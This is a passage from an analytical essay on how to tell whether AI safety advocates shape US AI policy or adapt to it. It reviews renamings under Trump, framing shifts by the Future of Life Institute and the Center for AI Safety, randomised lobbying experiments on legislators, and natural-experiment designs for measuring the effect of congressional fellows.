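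The order may have made the word "superintelligence" less useful to advocates, because anyone who calls for a ban on superintelligence is, by the order's definition, calling for a ban on all AI.

Companies provide the clearest evidence that access affects vocabulary. Some of their representatives told Lawler they planned to say "SI" when meeting the president and working with the federal government. Others did not expect the term to catch on elsewhere. In a poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Some politicians refused to go along with Trump. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for the most powerful language models, if at all.

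NIST adopted the new term quickly. A web page it published in 2017, nine years before the order, is now titled *Super intelligence*. NIST last edited the page on 30 September 2026, and by 12 October the testing centre was called CAISSI.

### White House direction of the centre's staff

The White House also sought more control over the centre's staff, which could matter more than its name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The next month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two former officials who said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.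 Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The AP did not identify any finding that the White House changed. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, before the moves that Reuters described. But two White House officials had been invited to help manage the centre about four months earlier, so they could have been involved in the decision to stop publishing, though neither story shows that they were.

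Advocates cannot cite test results that the centre does not publish, so the White House could weaken their arguments without speaking to them, by keeping results private. Doing so would also give the groups a reason to court the White House instead of the centre's technical staff, and to describe their proposals in the president's terms.

### The same organisations under Biden and Trump

The Future of Life Institute changed its presentation more than its demands. In June 2024, under President Biden, it published recommendations on the Senate's plan for AI, with sections on national security, export controls and American innovation (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Nine months later, it responded to the Trump administration's consultation with *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), which opened with a section on how to "protect the presidency" from losing power to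 an uncontrolled AI or a competing authority. In a summary of the document, the institute also stressed the need to protect American workers and keep AI free of "ideological agendas".

The institute was pitching to a Republican president, but its first recommendation was a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. Two years after publishing its letter calling for a six-month pause, it was still making demands that the government would refuse.

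The Future of Life Institute did not avoid public conflict either. In an April 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, its policy director, Mark Brakel, criticised AI companies for presenting regulation as a surrender to China (Brakel, 2025). In March 2026 the institute called a White House plan to override state AI laws a "handout to Big Tech" and attacked David Sacks by name (Future of Life Institute, 2026). But a huge cryptocurrency donation had given the institute unusual independence, and a small group that needed government contracts might have been more careful.

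The Center for AI Safety seems to have changed its framing more. In its May 2023 statement, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and did not mention competition. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answered the 2025 consultation by saying that the United States had to "stay ahead in the race" (*CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*). However, the statement was a single sentence addressed to the world, while the later document answered a US government request for advice, so some of the difference would probably have appeared even if nobody at the centre had changed their mind.

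A common shock may explain some of it too. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 came close to the best American models on many tests, and could have pushed both officials and advocates towards talk of a race with China. But such talk had started earlier. The AI Now Institute points to an October 2024 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued for investing in AI to strengthen the US position against China. Comparing documents from before and after January 2025 would therefore miss the start of the shift.

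Advocates can also seem to support a government more than they do if they praise only the policies they like. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published the day the plan was released, Bullock (2025) singled out the plan's section on testing models for national security risks. This shows that part of the plan appealed to him, but not that he had changed his views to match it.

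### Did advocates start talking about security first?

Some people working on AI risk were making security arguments long before either institute changed its name. In February 2018, researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CNAS, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. CSET opened in 2019 with "security" in its name, and it recommended chip controls before the government issued its rules in October 2022.

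These dates rule out the simplest version of reverse influence, in which advocates adopted the security frame only after governments renamed the institutes in 2025. They also make it plausible that advocates helped spread it. Officials who moved from CSET to the National Security Council could have taken it with them.

Officials in Washington were already interested in AI and national security before CSET opened. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became a member. Matheny had come from a senior post in American intelligence research. CSET and Open Philanthropy may have chosen security because they thought it was the most important problem, because officials would listen, or for both reasons. Internal planning documents from 2018 might settle this if they show which other subjects the founders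 considered and why they rejected them.

Advocates could also have introduced the security frame and later come under pressure to use it more. For example, a group that was early to the subject might have devoted a fifth of its work to security in 2022 and, in response to government, four-fifths in 2026. A researcher who checked only the date of its first security paper would see that the group was early but miss the later change.

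### How adapting can look like winning

Preference attainment, the match between a policy and what a group wanted, rises when the group moves its demands closer to the government's plans. Suppose a safety group has ten demands, and the government intends to adopt three of them whatever the group does. The group's success rate is 30%. If the group then drops five demands that the government would refuse and adds two policies that the government was already planning, the government adopts five of its seven demands. The group's success rate rises to 71%, even though it hasn't changed what the government does.

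Scoring the same policies against the original ten demands would still give 30%. Researchers should therefore use a list of demands written before the group could have known what the government wanted. Such a list is hard to find because advocates often hear about plans before they become public. Even an early list may leave out requests the group thought hopeless.

Adapting can also help a group gain real influence. Suppose the group gets a meeting because its list is more moderate, and there it persuades officials to adopt one of the two remaining demands. The government has now adopted six of the group's seven demands, or 86%, but the group's influence accounts for only one of those six. Whether adapting was worthwhile depends on what the group might have achieved by continuing to argue for the five demands it dropped.

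### A fair test of who spoke first

A lead-lag test compares dated documents to see whether changes in one side's language come before changes in the other's. Schiff could run one on AI tweets because he had weekly counts for three years. Safety groups may publish only a few major policy documents a year, and the two institutes' later renamings provide only three events. A researcher would need many more documents, and these would have to include drafts, emails and private submissions because officials may work on an announcement for months before they publish it.

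The researcher would also have to code meanings, not only words. Counting uses of "superintelligence" would suggest that the government had followed advocates, while coding its meaning would show that the word meant something else in Trump's order. For each document, coders should separately record the risk described, the policy requested and the reason given. They should not know who wrote each document or when, so that their expectations do not affect their judgements.

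It is fairest to compare documents written for the same purpose, such as answers to a 2023 and a 2025 consultation, rather than a consultation answer and an open letter. The analysis should also follow the same organisations over time. If two of ten groups mainly discuss security, and five new security groups then appear, the share rises from 20% to 47% without any group changing its approach. Governments might still have caused that rise by making it easier for security groups to find money and access, but they would not have changed what the original ten said.

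Even when a group's proposals predate a policy, the group may have written them in anticipation of what the government would want. Trump won the election on 5 November 2024. If a group rewrote its proposals that December to suit him, it would seem to have influenced the policies he announced in 2025, even though it made the changes because he won.

Comparing a group's submissions to different audiences would help with this problem. On a known date, the federal government made "Super Intelligence", written as two capitalised words, its official term for all AI. This usage is unusual, and California's agencies kept the old term. If a safety group starts to use "SI" in its submissions to federal agencies but not in those to California, the federal government is the likely cause. To learn whether the government also changed what the group wanted, a researcher would have to compare the policies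 requested in the two sets of submissions.

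## What have experiments on legislators found?

Advocates usually choose which officials to approach, and officials choose whom to meet. In a randomised experiment, researchers instead use a lottery to choose which offices get a briefing. This deals with common shocks, selective recruitment and reverse influence. A shock such as ChatGPT's release reaches both briefed and unbriefed offices. Offices that already worry about AI end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Officials may have shaped what the advocates say, but they can't affect the draw, so reverse influence can't cause a difference between the two groups.

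In the invented example of 200 offices, those with ties backed the bill far more often, although the ties had no effect. If a lottery had assigned 100 ties, about 50 of the 100 worried offices would have received one. About 45 offices with ties and 45 without would then have backed the bill, and the gap would have disappeared.

The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀, the influence that nobody can observe in a single office. A lottery can still put more supporters in one group than the other by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of the resulting error in the estimate. With 100 offices in each group and 45% support, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

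An experiment also measures only the effect of what was randomly assigned. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a collection of such studies by the American education campaign 50CAN, recommends experiments for "concrete, tactical questions" and not for settling every debate about advocacy.

### Emails about AI

The main experiment on AI policy took place in late 2021. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how the researchers and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the approximately 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. The messages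 also framed AI as a matter of either economics and international competition or ethics. They invited legislators to a webinar that December, and the researchers recorded who clicked on a link, registered or attended.

The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* found that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control messages. The Schiffs conclude that stories work as well as expertise. Both figures are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would have brought the rate to only 6.7%. The ethical and economic frames did equally well. Engagement was higher in well-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

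The Schiffs call the stories persuasive, but a legislator who thought fears about AI were nonsense could still have clicked out of curiosity. The experiment measured nothing after the webinar, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed a vote or proposed a bill. Because the control group also received emails from the think tank, the experiment compares kinds of email and can't show the effect of contact itself. The frames covered only competition and ethics, so it's unknown how legislators would have reacted to a warning about human extinction.

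*Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022) reported the results by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The release gave legislators more reason to open an email about AI, but it probably also increased the number of such emails they receive, so the same messages might be more or less effective today. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on AI policy with legislators since.

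### A staffer's briefings

Experiments on other subjects have gone further and measured legislators' public positions. In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, ran one in the lower house of a southern state he does not name (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). He worked for the legislature's Veterans Caucus and prepared one-page reports on 16 bills intended to help veterans. He then arranged to brief each of 76 legislators on four of the bills, chosen by lottery.

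This gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators cosponsored (publicly signed on to) the bill in 13.5% of the pairs with a briefing and 8.1% of those without. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points. The standard error was 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

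The briefings mainly affected legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same colleague's other bills, and hardly affected those least inclined to do so. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that information mostly helps allies, but the comparison is less secure than the overall result because the lottery did not assign legislators' sympathies. The published article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018), warns that better information may therefore increase polarisation.

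One bill had a serious drafting error, and the briefing on it was critical. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, and 93% of the legislators without a briefing voted for the bill, but support was 17 points lower among those with one. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, so the result could be a fluke, but it suggests that legislators responded to what the briefings contained and not just to the attention.

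### The same information from lobbyists

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether outside advocates could do the same. They ran their first experiment in 2016 in the same southern legislature. They randomly assigned some legislators to the caucus staffer and others to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned there. Both gave the same information about veterans' bills in person. The other three experiments were in a northern state with a well-staffed legislature. There, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

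| Experiment | Source of the information | Legislators in study | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, 2016 | Citizen advocate | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Veterans, 2016 | Legislative staffer | 81 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| Education, 2016 | College lobbyist | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Education, 2017 | College lobbyist | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
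| Education, 2018 | Trade association president | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the first two education experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent a research sheet on a given programme only to those chosen by lottery, so the comparison measures the effect of the sheet, not of the request. In 2018 the control group received no email, and nobody in either group tweeted. Sending the sheet repeatedly didn't help either, as legislators who got it in both 2016 and 2017 supported the programme in one case out of 85, compared with two out of 85 for those who never got it.

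Tweets of support were so rare that these experiments could have missed a modest effect. Zelizer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 60%. The same proportional increase in tweeting, from about 3% to about 5%, would have been too small for either experiment to detect reliably. However, both estimates were slightly negative, so there is no sign of such an effect.

The staffer's raw gap is 10.4 points, but the adjusted estimate is 4.0, because the lottery happened to give him more than his share of two popular bills. Suppose 60% of legislators cosponsor a popular bill and 10% cosponsor an ordinary one, regardless of what they are told. If the popular bill makes up 30% of the staffer's briefings and 20% of the control group's cases, support will be 25% in his group and 20% in the control group. That 5-point gap would appear even though he persuaded nobody. Comparing the two groups' support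 for the same bill removes this error.

The remaining 4.0 points are only 1.3 times the standard error, so the 2016 experiment alone does not show that the staffer had an effect. The 5.2-point difference between his estimated effect and the advocate's could also be due to chance. Camp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer. Their best evidence is that the estimate is close to the previous year's more precise estimate of 5.0 points. Another analysis of the 2016 data, in the supplement to Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, covers only legislators who shared offices. In that analysis, the estimated effect is 4.4 points for the staffer and 0.7 for the advocate, each with a standard error of more than 3.5.

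There was also only one staffer and one advocate, so any real difference might come from the two people rather than their positions. Zelizer gave the 2015 briefings himself, as he said in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022), and Camp and colleagues describe the 2016 staffer as the same person. He had designed the research and had a stake in its success, and he may have been better than the advocate at explaining bills.

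Still, insiders may persuade better than outsiders, which matters for AI policy. Zelizer was an unpaid intern with a desk in a legislative office, much like a fellow on an outside salary. Access can't explain the contrast, since the advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators. Camp and colleagues suggest that non-partisan staff have more credibility. If they are right, a safety group could gain more from one placement than from many meetings. But Zelizer worked for a bipartisan caucus and told legislators that it had not endorsed the bills. Legislators might trust a fellow less if they knew the fellow's funder had strong views on AI, but none of these experiments tested that.

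### When a briefing reaches the office next door

Most legislators in the southern state shared a suite with one or two colleagues, and their assistants sat in a common room. Zelizer noticed that the assistants talked all day, so he used the 2015 and 2016 experiments to estimate whether briefing one legislator also affected suitemates who did not receive the briefing.

Suite-mates tend to be friends from the same party, and friendship may explain why two of them usually support the same bills. This is the homophily problem that Shalizi and Thomas described. *Is Position-Taking Contagious* (2019), Zelizer's article on the two experiments, avoids this problem by using the lottery. Friendship can't explain why a legislator becomes more likely to support a bill when the lottery picks a suite-mate for a briefing on it.

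In his thesis, Zelizer estimated an effect of 4.5 points on the briefed legislator and 3.5 on the suite-mate, or 79% as much. He later put the ratio at about 60% in an interview with Grossmann. The 2015 data alone show no effect on suite-mates, so the finding depends heavily on the second year. The timing is at least plausible, since briefed legislators began to sign on around the eighth or ninth week of the session and their suite-mates a few weeks later, according to Zelizer (2019), *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*.

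Such spillover can make influence look smaller than it is. Suppose a briefing raises support by 5 points in the office that receives it and by 4 points in every other office, because staff pass the information on. Comparing the briefed office with the others would show an effect of only 1 point. A study comparing congressional offices with and without fellows could underestimate the fellows' influence for the same reason.

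### Restaurants, donors and mayors

The setting of a meeting may also matter. Christian Grose and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm in California for *Social Lobbying* (2022). A lottery divided all the state's legislators into three groups. The firm's lobbyist asked one group for meetings in their offices and another for meetings in a restaurant, and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy on social media.

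Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* reports that the restaurant group supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues give a figure of 12 points for the same experiment. One possible reason is that the 25-point figure counts only legislators who went to the restaurant, while the 12-point figure counts everyone the lobbyist invited. Each group had only about 40 legislators, so the difference between the two figures represents about five people. The restaurant meetings did most to activate legislators already close to the interest group's position, much as Zelizer's briefings had. If the result holds elsewhere, official records of meetings will miss some of the most effective lobbying.

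Money can affect who gets a meeting. Kalla and Broockman, in *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, studied a political organisation that sought meetings with 191 congressional offices on behalf of local members who had donated to campaigns. The organisation mentioned the donations to some offices, chosen at random. When it did, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. So a meeting does not always mean that an official and an advocate already agreed. But the experiment measured access, and the meetings may have changed nothing. It also concerned campaign donations, which are different from a foundation's grants to a think tank.

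Jonas Hjort and colleagues came closest to measuring policy itself, in a set of experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they randomly invited some mayors to a session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to raise revenue. More than a year later, the municipalities of invited mayors were about 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters. This is good evidence that research can change what a government does, at least when one person can adopt the policy at little cost and almost nobody objects, but few proposals from AI safety groups meet those conditions.

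### How far the results apply to AI policy

Most of these experiments tested a few emails or a single short meeting, while safety groups have stayed in contact with some officials for years. Multiplying the effect of one briefing by the number of briefings could overstate their total effect, since later ones may repeat what an official already knows. Zelizer found some sign that messages reinforce each other, because legislators responded most when both they and a suite-mate were briefed. But Camp and colleagues found no benefit from a second year of lobbying.

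A recent experiment on AI persuasion of the general public is another reason for caution, though it did not study opinions about AI policy. A single chat in a survey changed people's views, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports little change after much longer exposure in ordinary life. But a fellow who spends two years drafting bills may affect policy without changing anyone's opinions. Camp and colleagues intervened after other people had written the bills, and they acknowledge that lobbyists may matter more during drafting.

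National legislators have larger staffs and hear from more experts than legislators in a small state capital, so one more report should add less. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a well-known law such as Obamacare. Veterans' bills were popular, and none of the 579 registered lobbyists in the state he studied represented veterans, so legislators had little other information to go on. The same may have been true of AI in 2021, but by 2023 companies, academics and advocates were competing to explain it to Congress. Party loyalty may also matter more now. Early AI policy in the United States seemed bipartisan, and *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, examines whether that will last. If briefings work best on sympathetic legislators, a partisan split would limit how much they could influence the opposing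 party.

The experiments also tended to leave out the most powerful people. Zelizer excluded party leaders because they knew about his study. In the northern state, Camp and colleagues left out leaders whom the lobbyist needed to reach, and in 2018 they also left out important committee leaders. AI policy in 2023 depended heavily on a few people, such as Rishi Sunak and the senators around Chuck Schumer. An experiment on 200 ordinary legislators can't show how much an adviser influenced a prime minister. To learn that, a researcher has to look for accidental changes in who advised whom, or reconstruct the decision itself.

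### An experiment that a safety group could run

A safety group could measure the effect of its briefings by randomising the order in which it offers them. Few groups can brief a whole parliament at once, so many offices have to wait anyway, and a lottery would be a fair way to decide which ones.

Suppose a group wants to brief 600 legislators over a year. It sorts them into sets of legislators who share a party and have made similar statements about AI. Within each set, a lottery picks half to be offered a briefing between January and June, and the rest are offered one from July. Offices that share staff go into the same half, to reduce spillover. At the end of June, a researcher compares what the two halves have done.

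The comparison must include everyone who received an early offer, even those who declined. Counting only those who accepted would reintroduce selective recruitment. If early offers raise support by 6 points and half the legislators accept, the briefings raise support among those who accept by 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 points, provided an offer alone changes nobody's mind.

Such an experiment could detect only large effects. If 16% of legislators would support the group's statement anyway, the standard error of the difference with 300 legislators in each half is about 3 points. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the offers would have to raise support by more than 8 points. If half the legislators accept, the briefings would have to raise support by about 17 points among those who do. Zelizer's approach would help, because the group could prepare briefings on several AI bills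 and use a lottery to choose which ones to discuss with each legislator. That would yield several observations per office and allow comparisons between them. A briefing on one AI bill might change how a legislator thinks about another, though this is less likely when the bills have little in common.

Signatures are easy to count but commit legislators to little. Written questions, amendments and votes would be better measures. The group could also include a proposal that nobody else had made, such as an unusual deadline for reporting accidents, and check whether it appeared in legislators' amendments. It should choose these measures before the lottery, and the people coding the results should not know who had an early offer.

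An experiment on legislators can affect people who never agreed to take part, because it might change a law. In his thesis, Zelizer discusses this risk along with deception, harm to individual legislators and demands on their time. He used accurate information and bipartisan issues, kept legislators' names out of his results and got permission from party leaders. He briefed legislators without telling them that he would analyse their behaviour afterwards. A safety group should meet at least the same standards and could be more open by announcing the study in advance, although that might make legislators more guarded. If an office needs a briefing before an imminent vote, the group should not delay it and could leave that office out of the comparison.

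The group also wants to look effective to its funders, so an independent researcher should run the lottery, register the plan publicly and publish the results whatever they are. With enough people to give the briefings, the researcher could also randomly assign each legislator to hear from either the legislature's own research staff or the safety group. Ten briefers on each side, all with the same material, would test the insider's advantage much better than one staffer and one veteran.

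## Which natural experiments could separate the explanations?

Rishi Sunak's advisers were not chosen at random, but outside events sometimes make or break ties between advisers and officials in a way that is close to random. For example, when a legislator loses an election or a funder goes bankrupt, some advisers lose their connections while others keep theirs. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes ties for reasons unrelated to what officials think about AI.

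### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers usually analyse these events with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in tied offices) − (change in untied offices)

Suppose some offices take on a fellow from a safety group at the end of 2022 and others never do. The table gives the average number of times an office mentions AI in a year.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
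| Offices that took a fellow | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Offices that did not | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Difference | 6 | 9 | +3 |

In 2023 the offices with fellows mention AI twice as often as the others, but they were already six mentions ahead before the fellows arrived. Subtracting the change in the other offices from the change in the offices with fellows leaves an effect of three mentions. With *s* for ChatGPT's effect on every office and *f* for a fellow's, as before, the calculation is (*s* + *f*) − *s* = *f*. The subtraction removes any shock that hits all offices equally and any fixed difference in how much they care about AI.

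Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the fellows. The release of ChatGPT probably broke that assumption. In the invented example of 200 offices, 60 of the 70 tied offices were worried about AI, compared with 40 of the 130 untied ones. Suppose the release adds eight mentions in each worried office and two in each of the others, and ties have no effect. Mentions then rise by 7.1 in the average tied office and 3.8 in the average untied one. The method would estimate an effect of 3.3 mentions, all of it due to selective recruitment.

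Researchers often test the assumption by checking whether the two groups moved together before the event. That test is weaker than usual here, because worried and unworried offices might both have said little about AI for years when there was little news to react to. Their similar records would not show that they would react equally to ChatGPT. It is safer to look for ties that changed at another time, or for reasons unrelated to worry.

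The data for such comparisons partly exist. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) searches 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices between 2021 and 2025 for em dashes, which are common in chatbots' writing. Of the 262 offices with enough releases both before 2023 and afterwards, about three-quarters used more em dashes in the later period. The quarterly figures stayed flat through 2024 and rose only in 2025, so a simple before-and-after comparison would misleadingly suggest that the change began with ChatGPT's release. Anyone counting warnings about AI in the same press releases should therefore plot every quarter, and allow for the possibility that a chatbot supplied some of the later wording.

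### Lobbyists who lose their senator

Economists have used departures from Congress to measure how much a lobbyist's political connections are worth. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and did not recover. The fall was larger for lobbyists who had worked for more senior senators.

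An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), put the loss at about $177,000 a year for each lobbyist. The fall did not continue an existing trend. It also appeared in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, so it can't be explained entirely by lobbyists winding down their business before a senator's planned retirement.

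This is good evidence that clients were paying for the connection and not just for talent, since the lobbyist was no less talented the day after the senator left. The test doesn't fully separate connections from knowledge, though, because a former aide knows how a particular senator thinks, and that knowledge loses most of its value when the senator leaves. *The revolving door* (Draca 2012) therefore simplifies slightly when it describes the test as one in which knowledge stayed the same while connections changed.

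The study shows that clients pay for access, but not that access changes policy. Draca acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that clients got anything in return, though he doubts they would pay so much for nothing. They might have been buying early news of what Congress would do, which is useful even to a company that can't change the outcome.

Safety groups mostly don't sell their connections, but a researcher could run a similar test on their grants. If a think tank's funding fell whenever a staff member's former boss left government, that would suggest its funders valued the access, but it wouldn't show whether the official had listened.

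### Lobbyists who follow politicians

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) asked whether lobbyists follow a subject or a politician. They identified about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008 and treated a lobbyist's campaign donation to a politician as a sign that the two knew each other. Then they looked at politicians who changed committees. If a member of Congress moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who follows the subject should keep lobbying on health, while one who depends on knowing that member should switch to defence.

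Many lobbyists took up the politician's new subject. The issues handled by lobbyists with an earlier connection overlapped with the politician's new issues 17% to 77% more than average, depending on which other differences Bertrand and colleagues controlled for. The pattern held when they allowed for fixed differences between lobbyists and between politicians. It did not appear when the lobbyist and the politician belonged to opposite parties.

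Expertise still mattered somewhat. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician came from the other party. The share was around nine percentage points higher among specialists, as we would expect if politicians listen to opponents who know the subject. But a lobbying contract cost 8–10% more if it included someone connected to a relevant politician, and only 3–5% more if it included a relevant specialist.

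The committee changes show that connections affect what lobbyists work on. In the diagrams of the four explanations, this effect is an arrow from the government to the advocate, so the finding is closer to reverse influence than to influence. The study does not establish whether the lobbyists then changed any politician's mind.

When a senator moves from the Commerce Committee to the Agriculture Committee, an AI safety group has to choose between keeping up with the senator and getting to know whoever takes the vacant seat. Comparing meeting records from before and after such moves could show which it does, and so whether its ties depend more on personal relationships or on who controls AI bills. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

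Donation records can miss many ties between lobbyists and politicians. Bertrand and colleagues compared their donation data with the former aides in Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' study and found donations in only 40.5% of the pairs of lobbyist and former boss. If the public record of AI advisers has gaps that large, many offices with no recorded ties do have them, and comparing these offices with tied ones will underestimate influence.

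### Aides who change offices

Unlike the studies of lobbyists, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, looked inside politicians' offices. They tested whether House members who had employed the same aide within about six years of each other were more alike than their party, district, seniority and other recorded traits would predict.

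Members who had shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, were slightly more alike in legislative effectiveness. Montgomery and Nyhan estimated that a member's score would be 0.043 points higher if the linked members' scores were one point higher, on a scale where the average is about 1. In voting records, they found no link through senior aides alone (−0.003), but a small one when they added policy aides (0.028).

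An aide might move between similar bosses, so Montgomery and Nyhan ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where influence could not have produced one. Junior staff have little say over legislation, so members who had shared only junior staff should not be unusually alike in effectiveness. The estimate for them was −0.016, with a plausible range that excluded the main result of 0.043. Members who would later share a senior aide should not be unusually alike yet either. The estimate for them was 0.027, and its range, from −0.033 to 0.071, included both zero and the main result.

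The link through past and present aides was strongest in the 2003–04 Congress, at 0.193, but the link through future aides was even stronger, at 0.215. A chief of staff who has not yet arrived can't have made an office more effective, so much of the similarity in those years probably came from selection. Montgomery and Nyhan think their results reflect both similarity and influence.

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, criticise the study for assuming that staff are assigned to offices at random after controlling for recorded traits. They instead follow about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022. If an office writes more bills after an aide arrives and the aide's old office writes fewer, the aide probably caused some of the change. By this method, staff account for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between high-output and low-output offices.

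The timing makes selection a less convincing explanation. Output rose as soon as an aide joined and stayed up until the aide left, with no sign of a rise beforehand. Former aides also told Kao and Ji that people mostly switch offices to get promoted, which has little to do with how many bills the new boss is planning. But an office could still hire a productive aide just as it decides to do more, and comparing dates would not reveal this.

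Kao and Ji provide the best evidence of influence among the studies of Congress's staff, though mostly of influence on how much an office writes. The elected members accounted for most of the ideological distance between the parties. But on less partisan issues, staff accounted for about 80% of the ideological differences between offices. If AI was one of those issues in 2023, a fellow had more room to affect a bill's content than an aide working on taxes or abortion. However, Kao and Ji did not study AI bills, and they took their list of staff from the House payroll, which would probably miss a fellow paid by an outside organization.

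### Fellows who leave, arrive or just miss out

So far, researchers have mostly only proposed applying these methods to AI policy. Fellowships end on a set date whether or not the host office has lost interest in AI, so a researcher could compare how that office's AI work changes after the fellow leaves with how it changes at similar offices over the same period.

If a fellow did an office's AI work, that work should drop off when the fellowship ends, as Kao and Ji found with bills. If the work continues, the cause is harder to identify. The fellow may have changed the senator's mind, which could sustain the work for years, or the senator may not have needed persuading. The office might also have hired the fellow permanently or taken another.

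The best model for a sudden loss of help is the House's 1995 abolition of legislative service organisations, which were groups of members with their own paid staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* points out that most staff cuts hit a whole chamber at once, leaving no comparison group. The abolition took staff mainly from the members who had led these organisations, so they could be compared with their colleagues. A law that suddenly banned privately funded fellows would similarly take staff from offices with ties to safety groups and leave other offices for comparison, though officials would probably see it coming.

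Committee changes are a less promising test of influence. A legislator who leaves a committee that handles AI bills will have fewer chances to write them, with or without a fellow. Comparing departing legislators with and without fellows could account for this, but those with fellows may have cared more about AI from the start, and would then keep working on it longer even if their fellows had no effect.

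Fellows' arrivals allow a cleaner comparison, between the office a fellow joins and those she turns down. Horizon tells applicants that most fellows receive several offers. If two Senate offices make offers to the same fellow, the one she turns down is a much better comparison than a randomly chosen office, because it was also interested enough to make an offer. Horizon should have the records to make this comparison. The main flaw is that a fellow will tend to choose the office where she can get the most done, and that office might have done more even without her.

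Another test, called regression discontinuity, compares applicants who narrowly miss a fellowship with those who narrowly get in. If a programme scores applicants and takes the top 15, the people ranked 14th and 16th are probably much alike, so a large gap between their later careers would suggest that the fellowship mattered. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracked more than 600 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, but it included only people who got in, so the data can't show what they would have done without the fellowship.

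Even a good near-miss study would show only how a programme affects its participants. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* separates this from the effect on employers, who might otherwise have hired someone equally good. Surveys and regression discontinuity designs address the effect on participants, but none of the programmes the paper audited had published anything on the effect on employers. If the 16th-ranked applicant becomes a teacher while the Senate office takes a similar fellow from elsewhere, the fellowship has changed a career without changing policy.

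The other problem is the small number of fellows. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 congressional fellows for 2026. Suppose half of the applicants who narrowly missed selection would find AI policy jobs anyway. With 15 people on each side of the selection cutoff, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so the effect would have to be about 50 points for a study to have a good chance of detecting it. Pooling ten such cohorts would lower the detectable effect to about 16 points, but it would also mean including people far from the cutoff, where fellows and rejected applicants are less alike.

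### Two changes of government

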